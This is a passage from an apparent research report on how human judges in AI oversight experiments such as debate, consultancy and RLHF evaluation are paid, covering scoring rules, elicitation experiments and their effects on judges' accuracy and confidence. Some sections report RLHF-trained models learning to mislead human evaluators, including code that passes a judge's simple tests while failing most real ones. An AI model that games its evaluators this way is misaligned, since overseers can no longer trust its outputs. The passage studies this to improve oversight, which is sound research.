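There are many ways to set the threshold at, say, 80%. With a 50-cent bonus for a correct answer, the experimenter can pay 40 cents for abstaining and charge nothing for mistakes, or pay nothing for abstaining and charge $2 for a mistake. A judge should answer at the same level of confidence either way, but the penalty gives her more reason to read carefully. Suppose careful reading would take her from 50% to 90%. If abstaining pays 40 cents, she gets 40 cents for skipping the question and expects 45 if she reads, so reading is worth 5 cents. If mistakes cost $2, she gets nothing for skipping and expects 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 200 = 25 cents if she reads, so reading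 is worth 25 cents. But few people would sign up for a task that could cost them $2 a question unless the experimenter gave them a balance to lose.

Abstention helps against a persuasive wrong answer only if the judge still has doubts. If the argument has made the judge 70% confident in that answer, the judge will abstain under either scheme, but at 95% the judge will answer.

### Risk aversion and ranking prizes

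All of this assumes that the judge cares only about her average earnings, but most people dislike risk at least a little. Holt (2026), in *Belief elicitation and learning*, points out that under the quadratic rule a risk-averse person can remove all risk by reporting equal probabilities. In the one-dollar version, a report of 50% pays 75 cents whichever answer is right. An honest report of 70% pays 79 cents on average, but only 51 cents if the answer she favors is wrong. A risk-averse judge could reasonably prefer the certain 75 cents.

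More often she would compromise. If u′ is the extra satisfaction she gets from one more cent, her best report satisfies

q / (1 − q) = [p / (1 − p)] × [u′(pay if right) / u′(pay if wrong)]

An extra cent matters less to a risk-averse person when she already has more, so her reports above 50% understate her confidence. A judge who values money by its square root, a common textbook assumption, would report about 65% when she believed 70%. She would also need more confidence to answer rather than abstain. If a right answer paid 50 cents, a wrong one nothing and abstaining 40 cents, she would answer only when she was more than 89% confident, compared with 80% for a risk-neutral judge.

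One of Savage's suggestions was to keep the payments small, since people have little reason to fear losing a few cents. But small payments also weaken an already weak incentive to state confidence honestly.

A prize for the best score can push reports in the other direction. Suppose twenty judges answer the same question, all believe 70%, and the top quadratic score wins $20. If nineteen of them report 70%, the twentieth can report 71% and win outright whenever the favoured answer is right. That gives her a 70% chance of the whole prize, compared with a one-in-twenty share if she reports honestly. As others follow her, the reports climb towards 100%. Eventually somebody can expect to win more by reporting a low number, which would win alone if the crowd is wrong. The reports then reflect each judge's strategy for winning, so the experimenter can no longer infer beliefs from them.

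Ranking people on their average over many questions reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Reckless judges will usually lose, but a judge who is behind near the end still has a reason to gamble, and a judge who is ahead has a reason to copy her closest rival's likely report so that the gap can't change.

### Paying in lottery chances

The binarized scoring rule deals with risk aversion by making the judge's accuracy affect her chance of winning the larger of two fixed prizes, not the size of the prizes. *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) describes a version in which a person wins the larger prize if her prediction error is smaller than a random number, and the smaller prize otherwise. Suppose the larger prize is $8, the smaller prize is nothing, and the error measure is squared error. A judge who reports 70% for the Kudos Room has a squared error of 0.09 if it is right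 and 0.49 if it is wrong. The computer then draws a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, so she wins the $8 with probability 91% if the Kudos Room is right and 51% if it is wrong.

The numbers are the same as before, but they are now chances of winning instead of cents. Her chance of getting the $8 is 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)², which is highest when she reports honestly. Because she gets either $8 or nothing, honesty is the best choice even if she is cautious about money, as long as she prefers a better chance of winning to a worse one.

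The rule still depends on some assumptions. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) stresses that the prize must be worth the same to the person whichever outcome occurs. She must also be able to combine her doubt about the story with the stated odds of the lottery into one overall chance. Economists disagree about how well people do this.

In Hossain and Okui's experiments, people's predictions came closer to the true probability under the binarized rule than under the quadratic one. Each participant used both rules, and comparing the two might have affected their answers. *Replication* (Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh, 2020) reports the same result when different people were given different rules. Many experimental economists adopted the binarized rule as the best method available.

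### What happened when people saw the payoffs

Doing better than the quadratic rule is only weak evidence that a payment rule works. A more direct test is to tell people a probability, ask them to report it, and see whether knowing the incentives makes their reports more accurate. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, did this with undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. A computer picked a red urn or a blue urn. Participants were shown the odds, for example a two-in-ten chance of red, and reported how likely the urn was to be red. The correct report was the number on the screen. Each person did this ten times and also made harder guesses after seeing balls drawn from the urn. Two of the ten rounds counted for pay, with an $8 prize at stake in each.

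Everyone was told, truthfully, that the most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. Each group of about 60 people received different additional information. One group saw their exact chance of winning, for each urn and each possible report, next to the slider. The part of the menu above 50% worked like this.

| Reported chance of red | Chance of $8 if red | Chance of $8 if blue |
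|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% |

If somebody who knows the chance of red is 80% reports 70% instead, her chance of winning falls by 5 percentage points if the urn is red and rises by 15 if it is blue. Red is four times as likely as blue, so her overall chance of winning falls, but only from 84% to 83%. Unless she does this calculation, the lower report can look better because the possible gain is larger than the possible loss.

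Danz and colleagues counted any report that differed from the stated probability as false.

| What participants learned | False reports, all questions | False reports when the true chance wasn't 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Only that accuracy gives the best chance | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| Also a verbal description of the rule | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Full payoffs, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
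| Full payoffs | 41.5% | 52.8% |

Detailed information about the incentives roughly doubled the rate of false reports. Half of the participants who weren't given the details reported the right number every time, compared with 15% of those who were. Among those given the details, the average false report was off by about 17 percentage points. On questions where the true number wasn't 50%, more than half of their false reports fell between the true number and 50%, the direction the payoffs make tempting. Some participants said afterwards that they had stayed at 50% because it guaranteed them a 75% chance of the prize.

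Risk aversion doesn't seem to explain the false reports, since people's attitudes to risk didn't predict who misreported. The calculator helped, which suggests that some people had trouble combining the chances. Danz and colleagues attribute about a quarter of the false reports on uneven questions to this difficulty, and over a third to some other feature of the incentives. Another group wasn't told the payoffs at first, but saw after each round the chance of winning they had earned with their reports. Their false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two, so people can learn to misreport from feedback.

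In a further test, 162 people chose directly from the menu of lotteries without being asked about their beliefs. They knew the chance that the red ticket would count, but most failed to pick the option with the best overall odds. The older quadratic rule had the same problem in an online version, where explaining the incentives raised the rate of false reports from 25.6% to 39.2%.

Judges of AI have to form their own beliefs, so the harder guesses are closer to their work than reporting a number from a screen. After seeing balls from the urn, people had to work out a new probability, and hardly anyone got it exactly right. When the correct figure was some way from both 50% and certainty, 11.6% of those who saw the payoffs entered exactly 50%, compared with 2.9% of those who didn't. Seeing the payoffs had a smaller overall effect on accuracy than in the easy task, but it pulled answers towards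 50% in both.

This can change what a researcher concludes. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known study of gender and competition, asking participants how likely they were to have come first in a group of four. When participants didn't see the payoff details, men rated their chances 15 percentage points higher than women who had performed equally well, which matches the original finding that men were more confident. When participants saw the details, the gap was 4 points and not statistically significant. A study of AI oversight could be misled in a similar way. Judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment were overconfident when they claimed 90% confidence or more. A payoff table that moved those reports towards 50% would make the judges look better calibrated without changing what they believed.

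### Does the result hold up?

*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalyses the original Pittsburgh data and confirms the bias towards 50%. Sun (2022), in *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, found that revealing the incentives of another payment method also made false reports more common but didn't change how long people spent on the task. In a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) concluded that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful reports.

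New experiments at Ohio State University suggest the opposite. Healy and Kagel, in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, had students answer alone and in pairs that had to agree on a number by chat. The chats let the researchers see what students believed and whether they were trying to game the payments. One group used the binarized rule with its payoffs on screen, one had no payoff details, and one used a "price list".

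A price list is a column of 100 choices. In each row, the participant chooses between $8 if the event happens and $8 with a stated probability, which rises from 1% in the top row to 100% in the bottom row. Someone who thinks the event is 70% likely should prefer the bet on the event until the stated probability passes 70%, so the row where she switches reveals her belief. The computer picks one row at random and pays according to her choice there. If she misreports her belief, she gets the option she likes less in some rows. She never has to combine two sorts of probability, which some people in Pittsburgh seem to have found hard. However, the price list gives a weaker incentive to be honest, because a given misreport lowers her expected pay by half as much as under the binarized rule.

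When there were 12 red marbles in a jar of 20, 96.6% of individuals who saw the binarized payoffs correctly reported 60%, compared with 92.1% of those without payoff details and 91.7% of those with the price list. On a fair coin, the figures were 84.8%, 93.7% and 91.5%, in the same order. Far fewer reports were wrong than in Pittsburgh, where over half the reports on uneven questions were false. Results on harder questions were mixed. When pairs had to update a probability after one draw, 73.1% of those without payoff details got it wrong, compared with 59.5% of those who saw the binarized payoffs. On a question about an average, the pairs without details did much better, with 17.9% wrong compared with 45.7%.

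The chats contained little deliberate gaming. Eight of the 61 pairs under the binarized rule departed from a belief they had stated, compared with three of 61 under the price list, though Healy's 2026 course slides list only one for each. Some people played with the payoff display when they had no idea of the answer. One pair, guessing how likely students at a prestigious university were to know the capital of Australia, began at 90%, noticed that 100% seemed to raise their chance of winning, and entered 100%. This moved their answer away from 50%, whereas the usual error in Pittsburgh was toward 50%.

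Healy and Kagel's experiment differed too much from the Pittsburgh one for them to call it a failed replication. Their participants typed a number, while those in Pittsburgh clicked on a slider, and the slider may have encouraged imprecise answers. The payoffs beside it also changed with every click, which may have been distracting. Healy and Kagel also scaled the payments and displayed the question differently, and they think the results depend on the interface. If so, an experimenter can't assume that either study's results will hold for her own interface.

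Their most surprising test used the linear rule, under which anyone more than 50% confident earns the most on average by claiming certainty. They didn't tell the 60 participants which report would earn the most. On the jar question, 89.8% of individuals still reported 60%, and so did every pair. A few people noticed that exaggerating paid better, and one talked a partner into entering 100 where the honest answer was 60. Most either didn't notice or didn't like to lie. Proper rules may therefore contribute less to honest reporting than their designers suppose.

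Researchers also haven't settled whether paying for accuracy works better than simply asking. Danz and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which proper rules did better than improper ones, and improper ones did better than no incentive. But Healy lists a 2004 study by Offerman and Sonnemans in which the quadratic rule did no better than a flat fee. In *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared complex payment rules with plain questions online and found that the complex rules' theoretical advantages didn't always produce better data.

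### Paying judges to find out more

A judge can report her confidence honestly and still know very little, so it also matters how much effort the rule encourages. Under the one-dollar quadratic rule, an honest judge with belief p expects to earn 75 cents plus (p − 0.5)² dollars. If reading takes her from 50% to 80%, her expected payment rises by 9 cents. With a $1 bonus for a correct answer, it would rise by 30 cents. The bonus therefore gives her a stronger incentive to read, although her answer reveals less about her confidence.

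No proper rule with payments between zero and $1 could give her more than 30 cents, because a change of one percentage point in her belief can change her expected pay by at most one cent. The plain bonus reaches that limit. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020), by Jason Hartline and co-authors, shows that in general the best rule for encouraging effort has a V-shaped curve with its point at the person's initial belief, and that the quadratic rule can be very far from optimal.

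The position of the V's point matters when most AI answers are right. If a judge knows that nine in ten are right, a plain bonus lets her collect 90% of the money by accepting everything. Reading an answer helps her only if it might lower her confidence in it below 50%. To put the point at 90%, the experimenter could pay nine times as much for rejecting a wrong answer as for accepting a right one. Any drop in her confidence below 90% would then make rejecting the better-paid choice. The drawback is that a rejection would mean only that the answer looks worse than average, and many rejected answers would be correct.

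Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2021) asked which scoring rule yields the most precise forecasts. In their model, an expert must predict tomorrow's flip of a biased coin and can make practice flips today at a cost of c each. They derive an index that measures the expected error under any proper rule and find the rule with the lowest index. The work became a chapter of *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024).

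Precision is expensive under the quadratic rule. By a rough calculation, an expert who has seen n flips loses about p(1 − p)/n dollars on average because her estimate is imprecise, so one more flip saves her about p(1 − p)/n². She stops when this saving falls to c, the cost of a flip, which happens after roughly √(p(1 − p)/c) flips. For a coin near 50% and a cost of one cent per flip, that is five flips. Making the stakes sixteen times larger raises the number to 20, which only halves the typical error. Extra rounds with a dishonest adviser may help a judge even less, because the adviser can mislead her in a way that coin flips don't.

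Judges usually answer many questions for one payment. Hartline, Shan and colleagues (2022) study this case in *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort*, with classroom grading in mind. They consider two simple rules. One adds up separate scores for each task and keeps the total between a minimum and a maximum. The other pays the full amount if the person's reports pass a threshold and nothing otherwise. They prove that the better of the two always achieves at least a fixed fraction of what the best possible rule would. A threshold bonus like the one Ho and colleagues used for spelling mistakes can therefore be close to the best way to motivate effort, even though judges never state their confidence as a percentage.

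### What should judges hear about the scheme?

The safest approach on this evidence is to tell judges, truthfully, that an accurate percentage gives them the best chance of winning, and to explain the rule once in the instructions. Participants in Pittsburgh who got a short verbal description did almost as well as those who got no description. Healy and Kagel also recommend leaving the payoffs off the answer screen, though they would use the price list. In their online experiment, 95% of people passed a comprehension test when the binarized rule appeared only in the instructions, and 86% passed when it also appeared on the decision screens.

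Danz and colleagues were uncomfortable with hiding the details, since incentives that work only when people don't understand them aren't really working as incentives. An experimenter can offer the full rule to anyone who asks. In Pittsburgh, one of the 60 people in the group without details asked for it.

The reassurance also has to be true. It would be false under the linear rule, with a prize for the top score, or under a scheme like that of Wen and colleagues, whose bonuses deliberately discouraged a report of 50%. With the quadratic rule paid in cash, the experimenter can promise that honest reports earn the most on average, but a cautious judge may still prefer to hedge.

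Danz and colleagues suggest asking simpler questions when a precise number isn't needed. The judge could say which answer is more likely and earn a bonus if she is right, or say whether her confidence is above a cutoff such as 80%. Both are easy to explain, and a judge who misreports has to give a plainly false answer rather than change a number by a few points. If the study needs percentages, the experimenter can test the instructions in a pilot by including a few questions with a stated probability, such as a two-in-ten chance that the urn is red, and counting how many judges enter 20%.

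## What have AI oversight experiments paid their judges?

Kaur and colleagues reviewed 97 studies and found that researchers mostly set judges' pay by rule of thumb and rarely check its effects. Eight of the papers didn't mention payment.

In 36 of the papers, researchers explained why they used incentives, usually to make participants pay attention or to make an artificial decision feel more real. A few teams varied the amount to test its effect. One found that rewards affected overreliance, or accepting an AI's advice when it is wrong. Another found that the stakes did not affect how much laypeople trusted a model, at least over the narrow range it tested. The tasks and measurements were too different for these results to contradict each other.

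The advertised size of a bonus can also be misleading. In one study from the review, participants made a series of predictions and could earn $1, but the researchers checked only one prediction, chosen at random. If there were twenty predictions, each was worth five cents on average. Another study paid 50 cents for a forecast within five percentiles of a student's true rank, and ten cents less for each further five percentiles of error. Reducing an error from 40 percentiles to 30 would not have increased the payment.

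Kaur and colleagues covered only crowdwork and stopped their search in November 2023. Most AI oversight experiments are newer or used other kinds of judges, but their pay schemes are just as varied.

| Experiment | Judges | Pay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | 194 Mechanical Turk workers | 15 cents a question, plus 40 cents if right | 68–72% right with arguments and quotations |
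| Michael and colleagues | 19 university employees, mostly student debaters | Hourly wage, whatever the score | 84% right after human debate, 74% after human consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 annotators from the platform Pareto | No rate in the main text | 88% right after debate, 78% after consultancy |
| Wen and colleagues, reading | 35 freelancers | $3 if right, $1.50 otherwise | 57% right before RLHF, 42% after |
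| Wen and colleagues, programming | 10 students | $9 or $4 if right, $2 if unsure, $2 or $1 if wrong | 69% right before RLHF, 54% after |
| Carro and colleagues | 507 Prolific participants in five conditions | No rate in the main text | 58% right after debate, 49% after consultancy |
| Liu and colleagues (the detective story) | 369 people | Extra money for naming the real culprit | Biased rewrites moved verdicts 8.6 points |

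Across three experiments in the table, judges with more money at stake did worse, but their working conditions also differed. Michael and colleagues' judges lost no money when they were wrong, and 84% of their verdicts after human debates were right. Parrish and colleagues' judges had 40 cents at stake for up to 90 seconds of work, or about 27 cents a minute, and did worse. Wen and colleagues' readers had 50 cents a minute at stake and did worst of the three. However, Michael and colleagues' judges could take as long as they liked and question the debaters, while Wen and colleagues' readers had three minutes and, in the worst case, faced a model trained to win people's approval. Where the pay scheme is known, every judge on a given task worked under the same one, so none of the experiments can show what a different scheme would have done. The details of each experiment still affect how far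 we can trust its results.

### Forty cents for a right answer

Parrish and colleagues ran the experiment that included the question about Si Pond. Their judges could read each question for as long as they liked, and then had 90 seconds with the full story of about 5,000 words. Some judges also saw the quotations that a writer had picked out for each answer, and others saw the writers' arguments as well.

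The researchers chose a low base payment and a large bonus to discourage guessing. A worker who was right 65% of the time would earn an average of 15 + 0.65 × 40 = 41 cents a question, or $16.40 an hour at 90 seconds each. But a worker who guessed blindly would be right half the time and average 35 cents a question, or $84 an hour if each guess took 15 seconds. A larger bonus wouldn't solve this, because with two options per question a guesser would still collect it half the time.

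The risk of losing the work was the better protection. About one question in ten was a catch trial with an obvious answer, for example because the argument for the wrong option was about something else. Workers who had seen at least five catch trials lost access to the task if they had got fewer than 60% of them right. A worker who guessed had a 50% chance of failing on the first five, and failure became almost certain as the number of catch trials grew. Only 6.2% of the workers lost access, and the median worker got 88.9% of the catch trials right. The workers who looked for spelling mistakes in Ho and colleagues' experiment seem to have been careful for a similar reason, since they could have lost their base pay for sloppy work.

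Most of the judges were trying, then, but more effort might not have helped them much. With quotations and arguments to read, the median judge used 57 of the 90 seconds allowed. Judges who spent longer on average were no more accurate. In a pilot that tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, accuracy hardly changed for judges who saw the arguments. By Ho and colleagues' test, this task was not effort-responsive, at least within two minutes.

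The arguments didn't help either. Accuracy was 63–70% with the story alone, 72–74% with quotations added, and 68–72% with quotations and arguments, depending on how the researchers had chosen the wrong option. In a survey afterwards, 21 of the 91 workers who replied said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. Mistrust of the arguments made no difference to accuracy.

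The bonus also didn't stop superficial features from swaying judges. For every ten extra words in an argument, the share of judges who chose its answer rose by about 1.2 percentage points. Each extra quotation added 4.2 points. Arguments for right answers were no longer than arguments for wrong ones, so length didn't indicate which answer was right. These effects are small, and the arguments compared also differed in other ways, but a judge swayed by length risked losing 40 cents.

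The writers earned $18 for each story, plus a bonus each time one of five pilot judges chose the answer they had argued for. The bonus was 10 cents if the answer was right and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend. Testing how well judges resist persuasive wrong answers requires wrong answers that are persuasive, and the larger bonus gave writers a reason to produce them. The researchers didn't tell the writers which answers were correct, but somebody who had read the whole story could usually work it out.

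### An hourly wage and a leaderboard

Michael and colleagues kept money out of the verdict altogether. Their judges were New York University employees who earned an hourly wage whatever they scored. The 19 participants took turns as judges and debaters. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's debate team, and six were members of the research team. After each session, the judge received a score of

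log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × t

where t is the number of times she had chosen to continue for another round. The researchers ranked the judges by average score on a leaderboard and asked them to get that average as high as they could. A league table may well motivate competitive debaters, and people who work on a study have their own reasons to care about it. A crowdworker who judges twenty questions and leaves might not look at her rank.

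The penalty of 0.05 was meant to stop judges from dragging a debate out until they had seen most of the story. To see when another round is worth the cost, we need to know how much a judge could still gain. If she is honest and believes her answer has probability p of being right, she expects to lose

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, before any penalty. This quantity, called entropy, measures her remaining uncertainty. It is 1 bit at 50%, 0.47 bits at 90% and 0.08 bits at 99%. Another round is worth its cost if she expects it to remove more than 0.05 bits.

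| Judge's confidence | Uncertainty left | Share that another round must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bits | 5% |
| 70% | 0.88 bits | 6% |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 11% |
| 95% | 0.29 bits | 17% |
| 99% | 0.08 bits | 62% |
| 99.5% | 0.045 bits | More than all of it |

When the judge is 90% confident, a moderately useful round is worth having. At 99%, the round has to settle most of her remaining doubt, and above about 99.4%, even a round that revealed the answer would cost more than it gained. This is a problem if a dishonest debater has made her confident, because the rule then gives her an incentive to stop when she most needs to hear the reply.

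The penalty that Michael and colleagues set for each extra round discouraged more rounds than they intended. They chose its size on the reasoning that a judge at 90% would gain from another round even if her confidence rose by only two points. A rise to 92% does remove 0.07 bits of uncertainty, which is more than the penalty. But if she knew that the next round would take her to 92%, she should be at 92% already. A real round might move her either way. Suppose it has a five-in-six chance of taking her to 92% and a one-in-six chance of taking her down to 80%, which averages out at 90%. Her expected uncertainty then falls by only 0.01 bits, so she should stop. If the round would instead take her to 97% with probability 80% and to 62% with probability 20%, it removes 0.12 bits on average and she should continue.

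That may partly explain why judges often stopped too early. The researchers also suggest that judges stopped because another round takes time and effort that the score doesn't account for. Money is an unlikely explanation, because judges paid by the hour earn more if they continue.

The scores themselves look odd next to the accuracy figures.

| Format | Verdicts that were right | Average score | Information gained per round |
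|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 84% | −0.89 | 0.09 bits |
| Human consultancy | 74% | −1.24 | 0.01 bits |
| AI debate | 78% | −1.20 | 0.00 bits |
| AI consultancy | 80% | −1.16 | 0.01 bits |

A judge who enters 50% at the start and leaves scores −1. In three of the four formats, the average judge did worse than that, even though at least 74% of the verdicts were right. The penalty for extra rounds accounts for only about 0.2 of the shortfall, and without it these judges would still have scored around −1. The rest comes from overconfidence. A judge who puts 99% on an answer scores almost one bit above the 50% score if the answer is right and 5.6 bits below it if the answer is wrong, so one such mistake cancels nearly six successes.

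The choice of scheme therefore affects which judges seem to be doing well. With a 40-cent bonus for each right answer, the judges in those three formats would have earned 30 to 32 cents a question, compared with 20 cents for tossing a coin. Under the log score, they would have earned less than someone who gave both answers a 50% chance every time. This matters if an overseer acts on judges' stated confidence, but an overseer who only counts verdicts can mostly ignore it.

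These judges also had help that most crowdworkers don't get. They learned the right answer after every session, and the group met regularly to go over debates that had gone wrong. They shared tactics for dealing with consultants, such as asking them to extend particular quotations or show why the other answer was wrong. Michael and colleagues don't mention pay when they explain why their debates helped judges and those of Parrish and colleagues didn't. They point to longer debates, judges who could ask questions, and a larger gap in knowledge between judge and debater.

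Accuracy also varied a lot between judges. The best two judged 36 human debates between them and were right in all of them, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. Some of this variation is luck, but it is consistent with Rydval and Ortmann's argument that ability matters more than pay. Choosing better judges might have raised accuracy more than a bonus would.

### Nine dollars for being certain

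Wen and colleagues paid readers $3 for correctly judging a model's answer to a QuALITY question and $1.50 otherwise. Readers who used all three minutes on every question would therefore earn $30 to $60 an hour. Programming students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and their pay also depended on how confident they said they were.

| Student's report | Pay if right | Pay if wrong |
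|---|---|---|
| 100% confident | $9 | $1 |
| 75% confident | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

Let p be the probability that the student gives to her preferred verdict. If she claims to be certain, she expects 9p + (1 − p) = 1 + 8p dollars. At 75% confidence she expects 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p. Certainty pays more when

1 + 8p > 2 + 2p

which simplifies to p > 1/6. It also pays more than the $2 for being unsure whenever p is above 1/8. Since her preferred verdict has a probability of at least 50%, claiming certainty always pays best.

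| What she really believes | Expected pay for "100%" | Expected pay for "75%" | Pay for "unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $5.00 | $3.00 | $2.00 |
| 60% | $5.80 | $3.20 | $2.00 |
| 75% | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 |
| 90% | $8.20 | $3.80 | $2.00 |

A student with no idea whether the program works earns the most on average by guessing and reporting that she is certain. So when a student reports 100% confidence in a broken program, we can't conclude that the program convinced her. She may have been 55% sure and reported 100% to try for the $9. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their payment rule is not a proper scoring rule.

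But the students don't seem to have chosen the reports that paid most. After RLHF, the increase in broken programs that they approved came mainly at 75% confidence, not 100%. A student who was 75% sure gave up $3.50 on average by reporting 75% instead of 100%. Caution is a poor explanation, because the lower report saves her only $1 if she is wrong and costs her $5 if she is right. Wen and colleagues suspect that students knew the problems were hard and were reluctant to call any program bug-free. In Healy and Kagel's experiment, too, most people under the linear rule stated their honest probability although exaggerating paid better. The 75% reports may therefore be closer to real beliefs than the 100% ones, since students had no financial reason to choose them.

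In the reading task, confidence didn't affect pay as long as the judge picked a side. A judge who was 60% sure could enter 75% or 100% and earn the same. Judges in this task made the additional errors after RLHF with 100% confidence. That may mean they found the arguments very convincing, or only that they lost no pay by entering 100% instead of 75%.

The verdicts are easier to interpret than the confidence figures, because under both payment schemes judges earned the most by choosing the side they thought more likely to be correct. The verdicts got clearly worse after RLHF.

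| Task and training | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, trained on judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest because the researchers trained Llama 2 and DeepSeek Coder models with seven billion parameters, which are small and weak by current standards. We can't use the percentages to estimate how often a person would accept a wrong answer from a model in use today.

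Reduced effort doesn't explain the change. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF. Programming students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The researchers had also removed weak judges during a practice phase, keeping 35 of 45 readers and 10 of 20 programmers. They dropped readers who simply agreed with the model and programmers who cheated or wrote careless tests. In the worst reading condition, the remaining judges were wrong 58.5% of the time, so they would have made fewer mistakes and earned more by guessing at random.

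The programming task shows why extra effort may not have been enough. In a pilot, students had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. To imitate a human judge during RLHF, the researchers therefore rewarded the model for any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests. The model learned to write programs that passed simple tests and were harder to read, so students relied even more on testing. One program passed all four of a student's tests and completely convinced the student, although it passed only 26.8% of the tests that came with the problem.

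Suppose four passed tests have made a student 95% sure that a program works. Knowing the answer for certain would raise her expected pay from $8.60 to $9, so further testing is worth at most 40 cents, even though a correct verdict pays $8 more than a wrong one. A larger bonus might make her write a fifth test, but if it is as simple as the others, the program will probably pass it too. She would need a harder kind of test, which a larger bonus won't help her write if she doesn't know how.

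### When the main text gives no pay rate

Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human judgments, which took more than a thousand hours, but they don't give a rate of pay or mention a bonus in their main text. They recruited 30 annotators and kept 21 after a test phase. To avoid using the answer key to select people, they looked at how well the annotators agreed with each other and how good their written explanations were. Annotators who wanted to keep the work therefore had a reason to agree with the others and write good explanations, however they were paid. Wen and colleagues, who reused some of these judgments to train a model, report that the annotators were told to do their best and had no time limit.

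Khan and colleagues' judges were underconfident after debates, whereas Michael and colleagues' judges were overconfident when they reported 90% confidence or more. Two other differences between the studies could explain this more simply than payment. Khan and colleagues let judges report only between 5% and 95%, so a judge who is right 99% of the time when she feels certain has to enter 95% and looks underconfident. The debaters were also AI models in Khan and colleagues' study and people in Michael and colleagues' study.

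The confidence figures were still useful. When Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts below 75% confidence in debates where the judge couldn't intervene, they kept 65% of the questions and accuracy rose to 94%. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy, so an experimenter who pays by the hour could save money by skipping that step, at least for debates like these.

Carro and colleagues also give no pay rate in their main text. They recruited native English speakers through Prolific with approval rates of at least 95%. Each person judged only one debate or consultancy, so they couldn't learn from experience within the study. In an earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues sorted judges by their prior beliefs about COVID-19 and climate change. Carro and colleagues report that debate helped their judges more than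 it helped Rahman's, although Carro's judges started from lower accuracy.

Payment matters most for Carro and colleagues' results on confidence. They asked judges to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 before and after the debate. Among judges who had read debates, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, as were 74.0% of verdicts given with a confidence of at least 75. The researchers also combined verdicts from small groups. Accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it with a simple majority vote, and from 45.8% to 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence, the highest accuracy of any method they tried with people.

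A weighted vote gives more weight to judges who report higher confidence. Suppose two judges favour the right answer with confidence 40 and 45, and a third favours the wrong one with confidence 60. The right answer wins by 85 to 60. If the third judge exaggerates and enters 90, the wrong answer wins. A scheme that rewarded boldness, like the one in Wen and colleagues' programming task, could easily produce that result.

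Anyone who wants to use weighted voting therefore needs to know whether the judges' pay depended on the number, and what the researchers told them about it. Only five of the 97 papers in Kaur and colleagues' review discussed how the researchers had explained the payment to participants. Kaur and colleagues have published a reporting template and a shared repository for recording pay schemes and the reasons for them. They suggest that researchers first decide which behaviour to encourage. For a judge of AI, that might be reading for longer, stating an honest probability or asking for another round. Rewarding one of these can discourage another, as the 0.05 penalty did.

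## Did changing the incentives make judges of AI harder to mislead?

One debate experiment changed its judges' bonuses partway through. The judges made fewer mistakes under the new scheme, but mostly because they answered fewer questions. Outside debate, a few researchers have varied how much people could earn by judging an AI's advice correctly. Higher pay made people less likely to follow a wrong AI through a maze, and it helped a little with film trivia questions that the AI nearly always got wrong. It is hard to say whether people got better at spotting the AI's mistakes or just trusted it less.

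### A debate experiment with two bonus schemes

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a second round to their earlier single-turn debates. Freelancers wrote rebuttals to the earlier experiment's arguments for each answer. Judges chose an answer after reading the arguments and again after reading the rebuttals, with up to five minutes and access to the story each time. On some questions, judges saw only the story and the quotations, so the researchers could check whether the arguments helped.

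The judge gave her verdict on a slider with seven positions. The middle position meant abstaining, and the three on each side meant slight, moderate and complete confidence in that side's answer. The researchers later changed what each position paid.

| Judge's report | Original bonus | Later bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Completely confident and right | +60 cents | +45 cents |
| Moderately confident and right | +45 cents | +40 cents |
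| Slightly confident and right | +30 cents | +35 cents |
| Abstained | +15 cents | +20 cents |
| Slightly confident and wrong | −5 cents | −17 cents |
| Moderately confident and wrong | −30 cents | −33 cents |
| Completely confident and wrong | −60 cents | −55 cents |

Let p be the probability that the judge gives to her preferred answer. Under the original scheme, reporting slight confidence beats abstaining when

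30p − 5(1 − p) > 15

which simplifies to p > 20/35, or about 57%. Under the later scheme the condition is

35p − 17(1 − p) > 20

or p > 37/52, about 71%. The paper gives these thresholds as 60% and 75%, probably because it compared the options only at steps of five percentage points. The same arithmetic shows which report pays best at every level of confidence.

| Report that pays best | Original scheme | Later scheme |
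|---|---|---|
| Abstain | Below 57% | Below 71% |
| Slightly confident | 57–63% | 71–76% |
| Moderately confident | 63–67% | 76–81% |
| Completely confident | Above 67% | Above 81% |

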